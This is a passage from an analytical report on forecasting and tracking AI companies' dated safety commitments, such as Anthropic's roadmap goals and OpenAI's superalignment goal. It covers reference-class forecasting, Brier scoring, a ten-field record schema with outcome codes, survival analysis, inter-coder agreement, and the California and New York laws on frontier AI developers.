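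The law's effect also depends on whether companies believe it will take effect on schedule. Mongabay's *EUDR is starting to steer company actions despite slow progress* (2026) reports experts' view that uncertainty about the law discourages companies from setting up the necessary checks. The EU has postponed the deadline twice, so companies that prepared for the original date paid for the work earlier than they had to, and competitors that waited lost nothing.

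## How should one forecast whether a safety deadline will be met?

A forecaster can start with success rates from other industries. People usually estimate a project's finish date from its plan instead, and plans tend to be too optimistic.

### Why plans run late

People who commit the planning fallacy believe their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. Excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later, the students predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% of all the students finished by their best-guess date. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished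 by that date.

The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did. A company's projects may likewise finish in roughly the order of their target dates, even if most finish late.

In another study, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts concerned their plans and how the work would go, and only 7% concerned past experience. Buehler and colleagues then asked some students to recall how close to the deadline they usually finished, but this did not significantly change their optimism. The optimistic bias disappeared only when students also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that could happen. Even then, their predictions were as far off as before, but no longer too early on average.

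People meet deadlines more reliably than their own predictions. Among students whose assignments had an outside deadline, 80.6% met the deadline but only 38.7% finished by the time they had predicted. Part of the gap is because the deadlines were later, on average 12.9 days away compared with 5.9 days for the predictions. The date in the Seoul commitments resembles an outside deadline, since governments proposed it and a summit followed. Anthropic's roadmap dates are more like predictions that the company has made public.

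A company's critics may be too pessimistic about its deadlines. In the last of the 1994 studies, observers overestimated how long other people would take to finish tasks.

Large construction projects show a similar bias in costs. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports average cost overruns of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. The estimates hadn't improved in 70 years. He argues that poor data alone doesn't explain the overruns, because the errors would then average out near zero and shrink as the data got better.

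He also offers the explanations that planners may sincerely expect too much, or may deliberately understate costs to get their project approved. The second explanation matters more when political and organisational pressure is high. A student gains little by giving a researcher an early date, but an AI company can gain a good deal by announcing one, so its dates could be too early for both reasons.

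### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg recommends ignoring the details of the plan at first and working in three steps:

1. Find a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Collect the outcomes and work out how they were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

A story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates how to forecast from the record of similar projects. He once helped a team write a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished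 eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

The expert had known all this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate. He just hadn't treated his team as one more case.

Choosing a reference class, the first step, is the hard one for safety deadlines. A narrow class, such as goals that Anthropic has set and closed, has seven members, while a broad one, such as all dated corporate pledges, has thousands, most of them about topics like eggs and emissions. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a class is harder for new and unfamiliar technology, and that the method can miss outcomes with no precedent.

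### Turning a record into a probability

With a small class, the raw success rate is a poor estimate. A company that has met one goal out of one does not have a 100% chance of meeting the next. A standard correction starts from a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, in which *a* and *b* work like successes and failures that the forecaster has already seen. If a company then meets *k* goals out of *n*, the expected success rate is

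(*a* + *k*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*).

Setting *a* and *b* to 1 treats every success rate as equally likely at the start. Anthropic finished three of the four deliverables in its roadmap on time, counting one that may have been a day late. The estimate for the next one is (1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 1 + 4), or 0.67, a little below the raw rate of 0.75. The 90% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.92, so four cases barely narrow down the company's true rate.

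Forecasts also need scoring. The Brier score is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the company meets the goal and 0.64 if it misses, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster announces *f*, the expected score is

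*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when *f* equals *p*. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore has no reason to exaggerate, unlike a company that wants the public to be confident.

### What forecasters said about superalignment

In June 2026, 218 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that OpenAI would announce by 30 June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment at 1%. NMorrison (2023) opened the question on 5 July 2023.

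Early estimates were much higher, though they come from slightly different questions. In July 2023, Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, gave the team about a 15% chance of success by the team's own judgment. His bet of 25 units had moved the price by a percentage point, so very little money was behind the figure. Around the time OpenAI's board fired Altman that November, Metaculus' *OpenAI solves alignment before June 30 2027?* stood at 11%, but that forecast was conditional on who became the next chief executive. The forecast on the main question had fallen to 1% by September 2025. Only three more forecasters joined in the next nine months, so the steady figure partly reflects a lack of attention.

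The question depends on what OpenAI announces, which may differ from what it achieves. OpenAI could announce a solution that few researchers believe in, or solve the problem and wait until August to say so. In July 2025, traders on another Manifold market, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, gave a 23% chance that OpenAI would admit after 2027 that it had no solution for superintelligence. That market was small, but the two probabilities together suggest that forecasters thought OpenAI would probably announce neither success nor failure.

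Manifold Markets' *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research before 2027?* shows how much the rules of a question matter. Its creator required a breakthrough roughly as important for alignment as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, had been for deep learning. One trader wrote that the title alone suggested "yes" but that the required breakthrough was a very high bar. The question would also resolve to "no" if the team dissolved first. The team did dissolve, and the market closed at "no" on 17 May 2024, more than two and a half years before the deadline.

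That was a correct reading of the rules, but the result reflected a reorganisation. OpenAI's other researchers could still have made a breakthrough before 2027, so using the result to estimate how often alignment research succeeds would count a management decision as a scientific failure.

The market *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* relied on the judgment of a well-known pessimist about AI risk. Its creator closed it at "no" three days later, taking one of Yudkowsky's reposts as confirmation. A trader had asked whether the "core technical challenges" were those OpenAI saw or those Yudkowsky saw, and the creator chose Yudkowsky's. Forecasters who agree completely about the research could therefore give different probabilities on these questions.

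### How accurate are forecasts about AI?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments). *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI tests, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

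Later forecasts often had the same fault. In an April–May 2026 panel survey, experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that leaders of AI companies were the main exception, since what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

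The bias isn't universal. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

This does not mean that safety goals will also be met early. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Customers are eager for better AI models, but carbon removal depends heavily on someone choosing to pay for it. Safety research is somewhere in between, since some of it improves products and some only slows them down.

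A company's decisions are also harder to forecast than technical trends. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best AI forecasters earned their reputations by extrapolating graphs and have done worse on politics and culture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* surveyed 421 people, whose median forecasts were close on most technical tests. Yet they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to High, which it did. Nobody could score a question about its persuasion rating because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

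Combining forecasts improves accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the group's median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical member's. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend.

AI systems can now supply many of these forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting bots. A bot can forecast hundreds of deadlines and revise its estimates every week, including for promises that few people would spend an afternoon on, such as an obscure company's promise to update a policy.

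### Two Anthropic goals due on 1 January 2027

Anthropic's roadmap sets a deadline of 1 January 2027 for automating its investigations of attacks and for centrally monitoring all its critical AI development work. By late November 2026, Anthropic had not reported finishing either.

A forecast needs a grading rule and a date for applying it. The strict rule requires public evidence that Anthropic met the goal as originally worded and on time, while the lenient rule only requires Anthropic to say that it did. Anthropic tends to announce outcomes late. For example, it announced the outcome of its 30 September goals on 19 October. It therefore seems reasonable to wait until 14 February, when its next Risk Report is due, before grading the forecast.

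That cut-off makes the lenient rule slightly harder to meet. Only five of the six closed goals that Anthropic says it achieved would pass, because the secure-environment study finished much more than six weeks after its original deadline.

| Reference class | Record | Estimate for the next goal |
|---|---|---|
| All closed roadmap goals, strict | 3 of 7 | 44% |
| All closed roadmap goals, lenient, no time limit | 6 of 7 | 78% |
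| All closed roadmap goals, lenient, within six weeks | 5 of 7 | 67% |
| Goals apparently still open 27 days before the deadline, strict | 2 of 6 | 38% |
| Research goals only, strict | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| Deliverables only, forgiving one day | 3 of 4 | 67% |

These estimates start from *a* = *b* = 1. The fourth row leaves out automated red-teaming, which Anthropic finished well before its deadline. As far as outsiders know, neither of the two remaining goals was met that early, so the fourth row is probably the fairest reference class for a strict forecast.

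Evidence from other industries can replace the neutral starting point. About 72% of companies seem to have met their 2020 emissions targets. If we count that rate as ten earlier goals, then *a* is 7.2 and *b* is 2.8, and the strict estimate for all closed goals rises from 44% to 60%. If we instead use American clinical trials, where 41% of sponsors reported on time, the estimate is 42%. The choice of comparison matters a lot now because Anthropic's record is short. With a longer record of 30 successes in 70 goals, the same two starting points would give 47% and 43%.

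The third step is to adjust for the specifics of each goal. Automated investigations should be the easier goal to meet. Anthropic limited its first efforts to possible cyberattacks on some of its products, and the system should improve whenever the underlying models do, as the red-teaming system did. A reasonable forecast is 75% under the lenient rule and perhaps 45% under the strict rule. The strict forecast is lower because Anthropic's public text doesn't define an "effective" investigation, and the company may not publish enough to show that its investigations are effective.

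Central monitoring is harder to finish. It covers "all" critical development work, so overlooking even one system, as happened with the contractor platforms, means failing the strict rule. The work also needs cooperation from many teams. But the goal's heading refers only to "moving toward" complete monitoring, so a lenient grader could accept partial progress. That suggests about a 60% chance of success under the lenient rule and 20% under the strict one.

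The adjustments are judgments, and another forecaster's could easily differ by 10 or 15 points. The choice of grading rule changes the forecast more, by 30 points for the first goal and 40 for the second.

If the outcomes were independent, the chance that Anthropic meets both goals, judged leniently, would be 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%. The outcomes are probably positively correlated, because the same company sets the priorities and judges the results for both, so the chance of meeting both is likely somewhat higher. It can't exceed 60%, the chance of meeting the harder goal.

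Suppose Anthropic says it has met the first goal and postpones the second. The lenient forecasts would score (0.25² + 0.60²) ÷ 2, or about 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to both. Two results can't show whether the forecaster has any skill, but a score over fifty deadlines would begin to.

### When AI does the safety work

Forecasters who use reference classes assume that the future will resemble the past, but AI may be changing how long safety work takes. Anthropic's automated red-teaming did in a day or two what had taken outside bounty hunters weeks or months. Records of how slowly people wrote theses or built railways may be of little use for predicting how long automated safety work will take.

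AI usually speeds up a whole project less than it speeds up the part it helps most. Suppose half of a ten-month project is coding and testing, which AI makes five times faster, and the other half is negotiation between departments, purchasing and approval, which AI doesn't speed up. The first half shrinks from five months to one and the second stays at five, so the project takes six months. Even if coding and testing took no time, the project would still take five. Central monitoring probably involves more of this slow work than automated investigations do, which is another reason to expect it later.

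Faster work also improves the odds of meeting a deadline only if the company didn't expect it when setting the date. A company that knows AI will save four months can set its deadline four months earlier and be just as likely to miss it. AI company leaders know this technology better than almost anyone, and Todd found that even the dates they predicted for AI progress were slightly too early.

AI can also enlarge the task, because as agents do more of a company's research, they produce more activity for a monitoring system to record and check. A goal set in February to monitor "all" critical work may cover far more work by the following January.

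Forecasters can allow for these changes by counting recent cases in full and older ones as a fraction of a case. If each older result counts as half, 40 successes in 50 become 20 in 25. The estimate hardly changes, but its interval widens to reflect that the older evidence is less relevant. It also helps to separate the parts of a goal that AI can do from those that need a human decision, and to find a reference class for each.

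The possibility of sudden progress could justify raising the 1% forecast for superalignment to 2% or 3%. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which AI researchers' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. But alignment has no test comparable to checking a proof, and OpenAI would have to announce success within seven months. Anyone planning for July 2027 should still assume that the problem will be unsolved. The choice of forecast also has little effect on the Brier score, since a forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 3% loses only 0.02², or 0.0004 points, on average.

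## How should safety deadlines be recorded and tracked?

Scoring a forecast about a safety deadline requires a record of what the company promised and what it did. Several groups record AI companies' safety promises, but the best-known records serve other purposes, and none seems to follow every dated goal from announcement to outcome.

### What the existing trackers cover

The Seoul Commitment Tracker covers one promise, to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project reported that ten of the sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of it. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Because the list of companies was fixed in advance, the result doesn't depend on which failures made the news.

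The letter grades are less useful for judging deadlines because they mix punctuality with quality. Anthropic had a framework before it signed, so its B- can't reflect lateness. A reader who saw only the grades couldn't tell a punctual company with vague risk limits from a late one with good limits.

The Midas Project's other tracker, Watchtower, records changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher sorts its recent cases by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. Watchtower is therefore the most useful existing tracker for finding revised promises. But it focuses on problems, so it can't show how often companies keep their promises.

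Giving each deadline its own entry also helps prevent mix-ups. Gallagher, for example, writes that xAI published its fuller framework six months past its "self-imposed deadline", but this confuses the Seoul deadline with the later one xAI set itself.

AI Lab Watch lists companies' safety commitments on one page, including commitments without dates. When the page was announced, its author intended to keep it up to date and asked readers to send in missing commitments, but it is unclear whether anyone still maintains it. Readers can check quickly by looking for a major recent change, such as Anthropic's February 2026 removal of its implied pause. The page was separate from the site's scorecard, so a company didn't automatically lose points for breaking a promise on the list.

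### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes the broadest comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The reviewers chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

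| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F |
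| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

The finding most relevant to deadlines is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Reviewers called this moving the goalposts, and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its change. Yet Anthropic's overall grade was C+ before and after it dropped the implied pledge to pause. Because the grade combines 37 indicators, a company can weaken one of its most important promises and make up the lost points on other indicators.

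The grades also don't show whether a company delivered a particular document. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba Cloud had published a safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute gave both a D- in that category, mainly because of Chinese regulation. The written findings are more useful here because they show that Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had no framework almost sixteen months after the deadline.

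Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises an objection about the panel. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several reviewers are researchers or advocates who share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, and Encode's Nathan Calvin publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. Reviewers less worried about AI might well have given higher grades. The objection is weaker for the finding on pause pledges, since anyone can compare the old and new policies.

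Mistral objected that the index penalizes open models. It publishes its models' weights, so the businesses that use them can build in their own safety controls. The objection is fair for indicators that reward filters on a company's own products. But Mistral could still publish the safety framework it promised at Seoul, and a company that can't withdraw a model after release has more reason to test it beforehand.

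Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, and they ranked in the bottom four. They may have lost points because they didn't fill gaps in the public evidence, or companies that do little safety work may be less inclined to answer questions about it.

The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. An average of about 2.7 could come from seven grades of B- or from four As and three Ds. Anthropic's score was so close to a B- that it would have roughly reached one if a single reviewer had graded the company a step higher throughout. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the July edition doesn't cover OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August or Anthropic's pause on general releases in November.

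### What to write down

A useful record needs ten fields: the exact words, the speaker, the date made, the date due, the kind of commitment, the resolution criteria, the evidence, the grader, an archived copy and the change history.

A record should start with the exact wording of the promise because summaries lose qualifications, as one summary of OpenAI's 20% pledge did. It should also name the speaker, because a chief executive's post on X carries less weight than a board-approved policy. If a promise appears in several places, the record should include each version.

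The date a company made a commitment shows how far ahead it was looking. The due date should be a single day, even if the company was vague. For Anthropic's interpretability goal, the record could give 31 December 2027 and note that the goal could also be read as due earlier.

Some goals contain more than one deadline. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* sets a deadline for the first phase of the secure-environment study and promises a decision on next steps within two weeks of finishing that phase. Each deadline needs its own record, or a grader who checks the first will probably forget the second.

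The record should classify each commitment as a deliverable, a research outcome, a pledge of resources or a threshold commitment. For a threshold commitment, it should list the trigger instead of a due date. AI Lab Watch recommends conditional commitments, in which a company promises to act if all its leading rivals will do the same, and says the company should explain what assurance it would accept that they will. The record should include that explanation, because otherwise the company can always say it wasn't sure about its rivals.

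The resolution criteria turn the company's wording into a test. If the company hasn't written a test, an outsider should write one before the result is known and label it as their own. The evidence field lists what would satisfy the test and, later, what the company produced.

The record should keep the date of completion separate from the date of the announcement, because dates in the evidence are easy to misread. Anthropic finished its data-retention report on 29 March, before the 1 April target, but its archive gives the status as "Completed May 5, 2026", which is the date the company decided against a follow-up goal. Anyone who copied the status line would wrongly record a missed deadline.

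The grader field says who reached the verdict. If the company did, an outsider's verdict belongs beside it, even when the two agree.

Archived copies protect against deleted text, and a change history shows what changed between them. The date on a page isn't enough to tell whether the policy itself has changed. Anthropic last updated its scaling policy page on 2 December 2026, but the newest version of the policy listed there took effect on 8 July, so someone watching only the page's date would have wrongly suspected a new policy. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version, which makes changes easy to check. For companies that don't, a simple program can compare this week's text with last week's.

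### Eight outcome codes

The outcome codes describe what happened to the original promise, because people and companies that relied on the original date still care about it, however good the reasons for changing it.

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met on time | The company did everything in the original wording by the original date | Anthropic's data-retention report |
| Met late | It did so after the original date | xAI's full framework, measured against its own deadline |
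| Met after redefinition | It met a changed version but not the original | OpenAI's research intern, if the original meant working without help |
| Revised before the date | It announced a change before the goal fell due and hasn't yet met either version | The secure-environment study from May to September 2026 |
| Revised after the date | It changed or retired the goal once the date had passed | Anthropic's alignment goal, retired 18 days late |
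| Missed openly | It said plainly that it had failed | 16 companies with emissions targets for 2020 |
| Silently dropped | It removed the goal or stopped mentioning it, without a verdict | OpenAI's July 2027 alignment goal, provisionally |
| Not yet due | The date lies ahead and the goal stands | Anthropic's central monitoring goal |

A grader can assign the codes by asking, in order, whether the company met the original goal, met a changed version, announced a change, or admitted failure. The first "yes" decides the code. If every answer is "no", the company has a limited time after the deadline to report before the grader codes the goal as "silently dropped". Ninety days seems reasonable, since Anthropic took 19 days to report on its September goals.

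The code assigned to a deadline can change. The secure-environment study was coded "revised before the date" until Anthropic reported on it in October. It is now coded "met late", if we accept Anthropic's judgment that it broadly achieved the goal. The code for OpenAI's alignment goal is also provisional, because OpenAI could still revive the goal before July 2027.

Goals that are too vague to grade don't fit any of these codes. They should stay in the record in a separate count.

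### Justified revisions and evasions

A company shouldn't have to finish useless work because it once promised to. The difficulty is that a company in trouble can also find respectable reasons for a change. A good question to ask is whether the company would have made the same change if the work had been on schedule. Outsiders can't observe the answer, but they can check three conditions that make "yes" more likely:

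1. The company announced the change before the goal fell due.
2. It gave a reason that it didn't know when it made the promise, with evidence that outsiders can at least partly check.
3. It set a new dated goal that deals with the same risk about as well.

A revision counts as justified if it meets all three conditions. A revision that makes a goal harder without moving the date needs no justification. Any other revision counts against the company, though it doesn't prove bad faith.

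The delay to Anthropic's secure-environment study is a borderline case. It meets the first and third conditions, but outsiders couldn't check the internal discussions that made the company doubt the project's approach.

Anthropic's change to the rule for updating its constitution fails because the company gave no new fact and allowed itself more time, though it did announce the change before the deadline. Retiring the alignment goal also fails, because Anthropic did it after the due date and set no replacement. The company did have decent evidence for dropping the goal's training-data check, but it would have been fairer to drop only that part in September and keep a date for the rest.

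The removal of the implied pause is the most important case. Anthropic announced it before declaring that a model had crossed the relevant threshold. But the company can hardly have learned only in 2026 that rivals might carry on, because its 2023 policy already had an exception for reckless competitors. Karnofsky could point out that the company did learn how far away the necessary security was. The third condition is harder to meet, because the Risk Reports and roadmap that replaced the pause can reveal a danger but wouldn't by themselves stop the company. The revision therefore fails, even for someone who thinks the new policy is more honest.

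### How a tally goes wrong

People remember failures more than successes, so a list of safety goals compiled from news stories can understate how often companies meet them. Suppose companies set 100 goals, meet 70 and miss 30. If reporters write about 60% of the misses but only 10% of the successes, the list will contain 18 misses and 7 successes, which is a success rate of 28% instead of the true 70%.

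The people who run the tracker should record each goal when the company announces it, before anyone knows the result. They should choose their sources in advance, such as every version of each company's safety framework and roadmap, and check all of them. For older goals, they can search archived copies of the same documents. They can keep a separate list of goals that people remember from elsewhere.

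Leaving out vague goals can also misrepresent a company's success rate. Suppose a company sets ten precise goals and ten vague ones, and meets seven of the precise ones. Its rate on the precise goals is 70%, but its true rate for all twenty could be anywhere from 35%, if it missed every vague goal, to 85%, if it met them all. A company could also raise its published rate by writing its hardest goals vaguely. Publishing the share of goals that nobody can grade would make this tactic visible.

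The third error comes from counting successes as soon as they happen, which can inflate the success rate until the deadline. A company can finish a goal early, but it usually can't miss one until the date arrives. Suppose a company sets ten goals for the end of the year. By June it has met four and the other six are open, so its success rate on closed goals is 100%. If it then meets three of the remaining six, the final rate is 70%.

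Anthropic's roadmap has this problem now. Three of its original goals were due on 1 January 2027. The company finished the red-teaming goal in October, so that goal is counted among the closed goals as a success, while the other two are still open. The simplest correction is to leave all three out of the count until January and then add them at the same time.

### Using goals that are still open

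Waiting for due dates wastes information, because a goal still open after ten months is evidence of how quickly the company works. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which counts each patient for the time the researchers followed them. The same method can estimate how many goals a company will meet on time.

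Suppose a company has set ten goals at different times, each with a twelve-month deadline. It met three, after two, four and six months, and missed the deadline for one. The other six are still open and were set three, five, seven, eight, nine and ten months ago.

Of the four goals with a known result, the company met three, or 75%. To use the open goals as well, the Kaplan–Meier method goes through the successes in order and asks what share of the goals still being followed remained unmet each time. All ten goals were open just before the first success, so 9/10 remained unmet. By the fourth month, one goal had been met and another was too young to count, so the share was 7/8. By the sixth month it was 5/6. The estimated chance of success within twelve months is

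1 − (9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6) ≈ 34%.

This is less than half the rate for closed goals. If we had counted every open goal as a failure, the rate would have been 30%, which is too pessimistic because some open goals may still succeed.

The estimate rests on very little evidence about the period near a deadline, when many projects finish, because only one of the ten goals reached the twelfth month. For example, companies rushed to publish frameworks just before the Paris summit, so an estimate made a month earlier would have been far too low.

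The method also assumes that newer goals are about as hard as older ones were at the same age, which would be false for a company that started with easy tasks. If some goals have longer deadlines than others, measuring age as a share of the time allowed makes more sense.

When a company retires a goal, the goal should stay in the calculation as unmet until its original deadline. Treating it as open would assume that it still had an ordinary chance of success, so a company could improve its estimate by withdrawing goals that were going badly.

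### Do two graders agree?

Two people should code each goal without seeing each other's answers. Cohen's kappa, which is also used when coding election pledges, can then measure how far they agree beyond chance.

The strict and lenient counts of Anthropic's seven closed goals give an example. Suppose a strict coder, who counts unclear cases as not met, marks three goals as met and four as not met, while a lenient coder marks six as met and one as not met. Both mark the same three goals as met and the alignment goal as not met, so they agree on 4/7 of the goals, or 57%. By chance they would agree on (3/7 × 6/7) + (4/7 × 1/7), or 45%. Kappa is therefore (0.57 − 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 0.22, which is poor.

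These coders agree on what Anthropic did, but they have different rules for late work, renamed projects and the company's own claims. Two people using the same written rules should get a much higher kappa, and if they don't, the rules are probably unclear. But kappa is unstable with only seven goals. It would rise from 0.22 to 0.36 if the strict coder accepted the renamed provable-inference prototype.

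Ordinary kappa also counts every disagreement equally, even though a disagreement between "met on time" and "met late" matters less than one between "met on time" and "silently dropped". Weighted kappa can account for this by giving partial credit when coders choose similar codes.

After measuring agreement, the coders can discuss their differences and ask a third person to settle any that remain. They should publish the original disagreements as well as the final codes. An AI model could cheaply act as an extra coder, but a model made by the company that set the goal would be a poor choice.

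### A live example due on 15 December 2026

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic promised a policy proposal on embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. It gave itself 57 days. A record as of 5 December would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words (main parts) | Anthropic will "develop and publish a policy proposal" about government support for "deeper access for independent evaluators", covering how they "are funded, what access they need, and how their independence is protected" |
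| Speaker | Anthropic, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Date made | 19 October 2026 |
| Date due | 15 December 2026, until midnight in San Francisco |
| Kind of commitment | Deliverable |
| Resolution criteria | The four conditions below, written by an outsider |
| Evidence | A dated public document, compared with the criteria |
| Grader | Two outside coders, with Anthropic's verdict recorded separately |
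| Archived copy | The roadmap as of 24 November, with another copy to save on 16 December |
| Change history | No changes by 24 November |
| Outcome code | Not yet due |

Anthropic's text leaves some room for interpretation. The goal's title refers to embedded evaluators, but the promise itself refers to deeper access for independent ones. It would be unfair to demand that the proposal cover only the embedded kind. Reasonable criteria are:

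1. Anthropic publishes the proposal between 19 October and 15 December, and anyone can read it.
2. It recommends action by at least one government.
3. It makes at least one specific recommendation on each of the three required topics: funding, access and independence.
4. It draws on Anthropic's own experience with evaluators, as the company also promised.

The third condition is the most important. A rule against evaluators owning shares in the company they assess would meet it, but a statement that evaluators should be independent would not. A proposal that covers only two of the three topics would fail, and the record should list the missing topic.

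Anthropic published two related documents before it set the goal, too early for either to count towards it. In September, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The proposal has to answer much the same questions. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published four days before the goal, explains how Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. Both documents mainly concern Anthropic's own arrangements.

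Anthropic had also drafted a confidential AI safety bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would have evaluators register with the US Commerce Department and would let AI companies pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Politico reported on the draft on 16 October, three days before Anthropic set the goal. A confidential bill can't fulfil a promise to publish, but it shows that the company had already thought about funding and independence, which makes this a fairly easy goal.

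The strongest candidate so far is the essay Amodei published on 30 November, a date that Eadicicco confirms. It was published within the allowed period and proposes five principles for US legislation, including embedded evaluators. But Amodei calls it an "early outline", and it covers a much wider subject than the promised proposal. A grader could count it only if it makes a specific recommendation on each of the three topics.

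Anthropic may decide the essay is enough. In July, it declared an earlier policy goal complete by citing a framework it had published four weeks before. If it does the same with the essay, the coders should apply the four conditions to the essay and record Anthropic's verdict beside their own.

No separate proposal seems to have appeared by 5 December, so the code remains "not yet due". An 80% chance that Anthropic will meet all four conditions on time seems reasonable, because it had done much of the work before it set the goal. If it publishes a suitable document on 20 December, the code becomes "met late". If it announces a new date by the 15th, the code becomes "revised before the date", at least until the new date arrives. Under the 90-day rule, the goal would count as silently dropped if the company reported no result by 15 March 2027. Its next Risk Report is due earlier, by 14 February,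 and should make the result clear because it has to cover missed goals.

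## Can laws and outside evaluators make deadlines harder to drop?

A public tracker can record that a company stopped mentioning a goal, but it can't compel an explanation or verify that the work exists. Regulators could require the explanation, and evaluators who work inside the company could check the work. So far, the laws mostly concern companies' safety frameworks, while the best-known dated goals are in essays, blog posts and roadmaps.

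### What California and New York enforce

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

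A company can still change its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for the justification. Anthropic dropped the implied pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026 and published its reasons. The law would have allowed this even if the RSP had been the company's legal framework.

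SB 53 would cover a dated research goal only if the company put the goal in its framework, and the law doesn't require it to. Amodei set the 2027 interpretability goal in an essay, OpenAI announced its alignment goal in a blog post, and Anthropic keeps its roadmap separate from its legal framework.

The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. A company that missed a deadline and said so would not violate this ban, but one that claimed to have finished a monitoring system it had barely started might.

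SB 53 also protects some safety staff who report violations or serious dangers to the authorities. That might have helped OpenAI's superalignment researchers, who feared losing their shares if they spoke out. But the law would probably protect staff who reported a shortage of promised computing power only if the shortage broke the framework or created a specific and substantial danger.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawfare notes that, like SB 53, it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The final version follows California's approach closely and also doesn't cover goals outside the framework.

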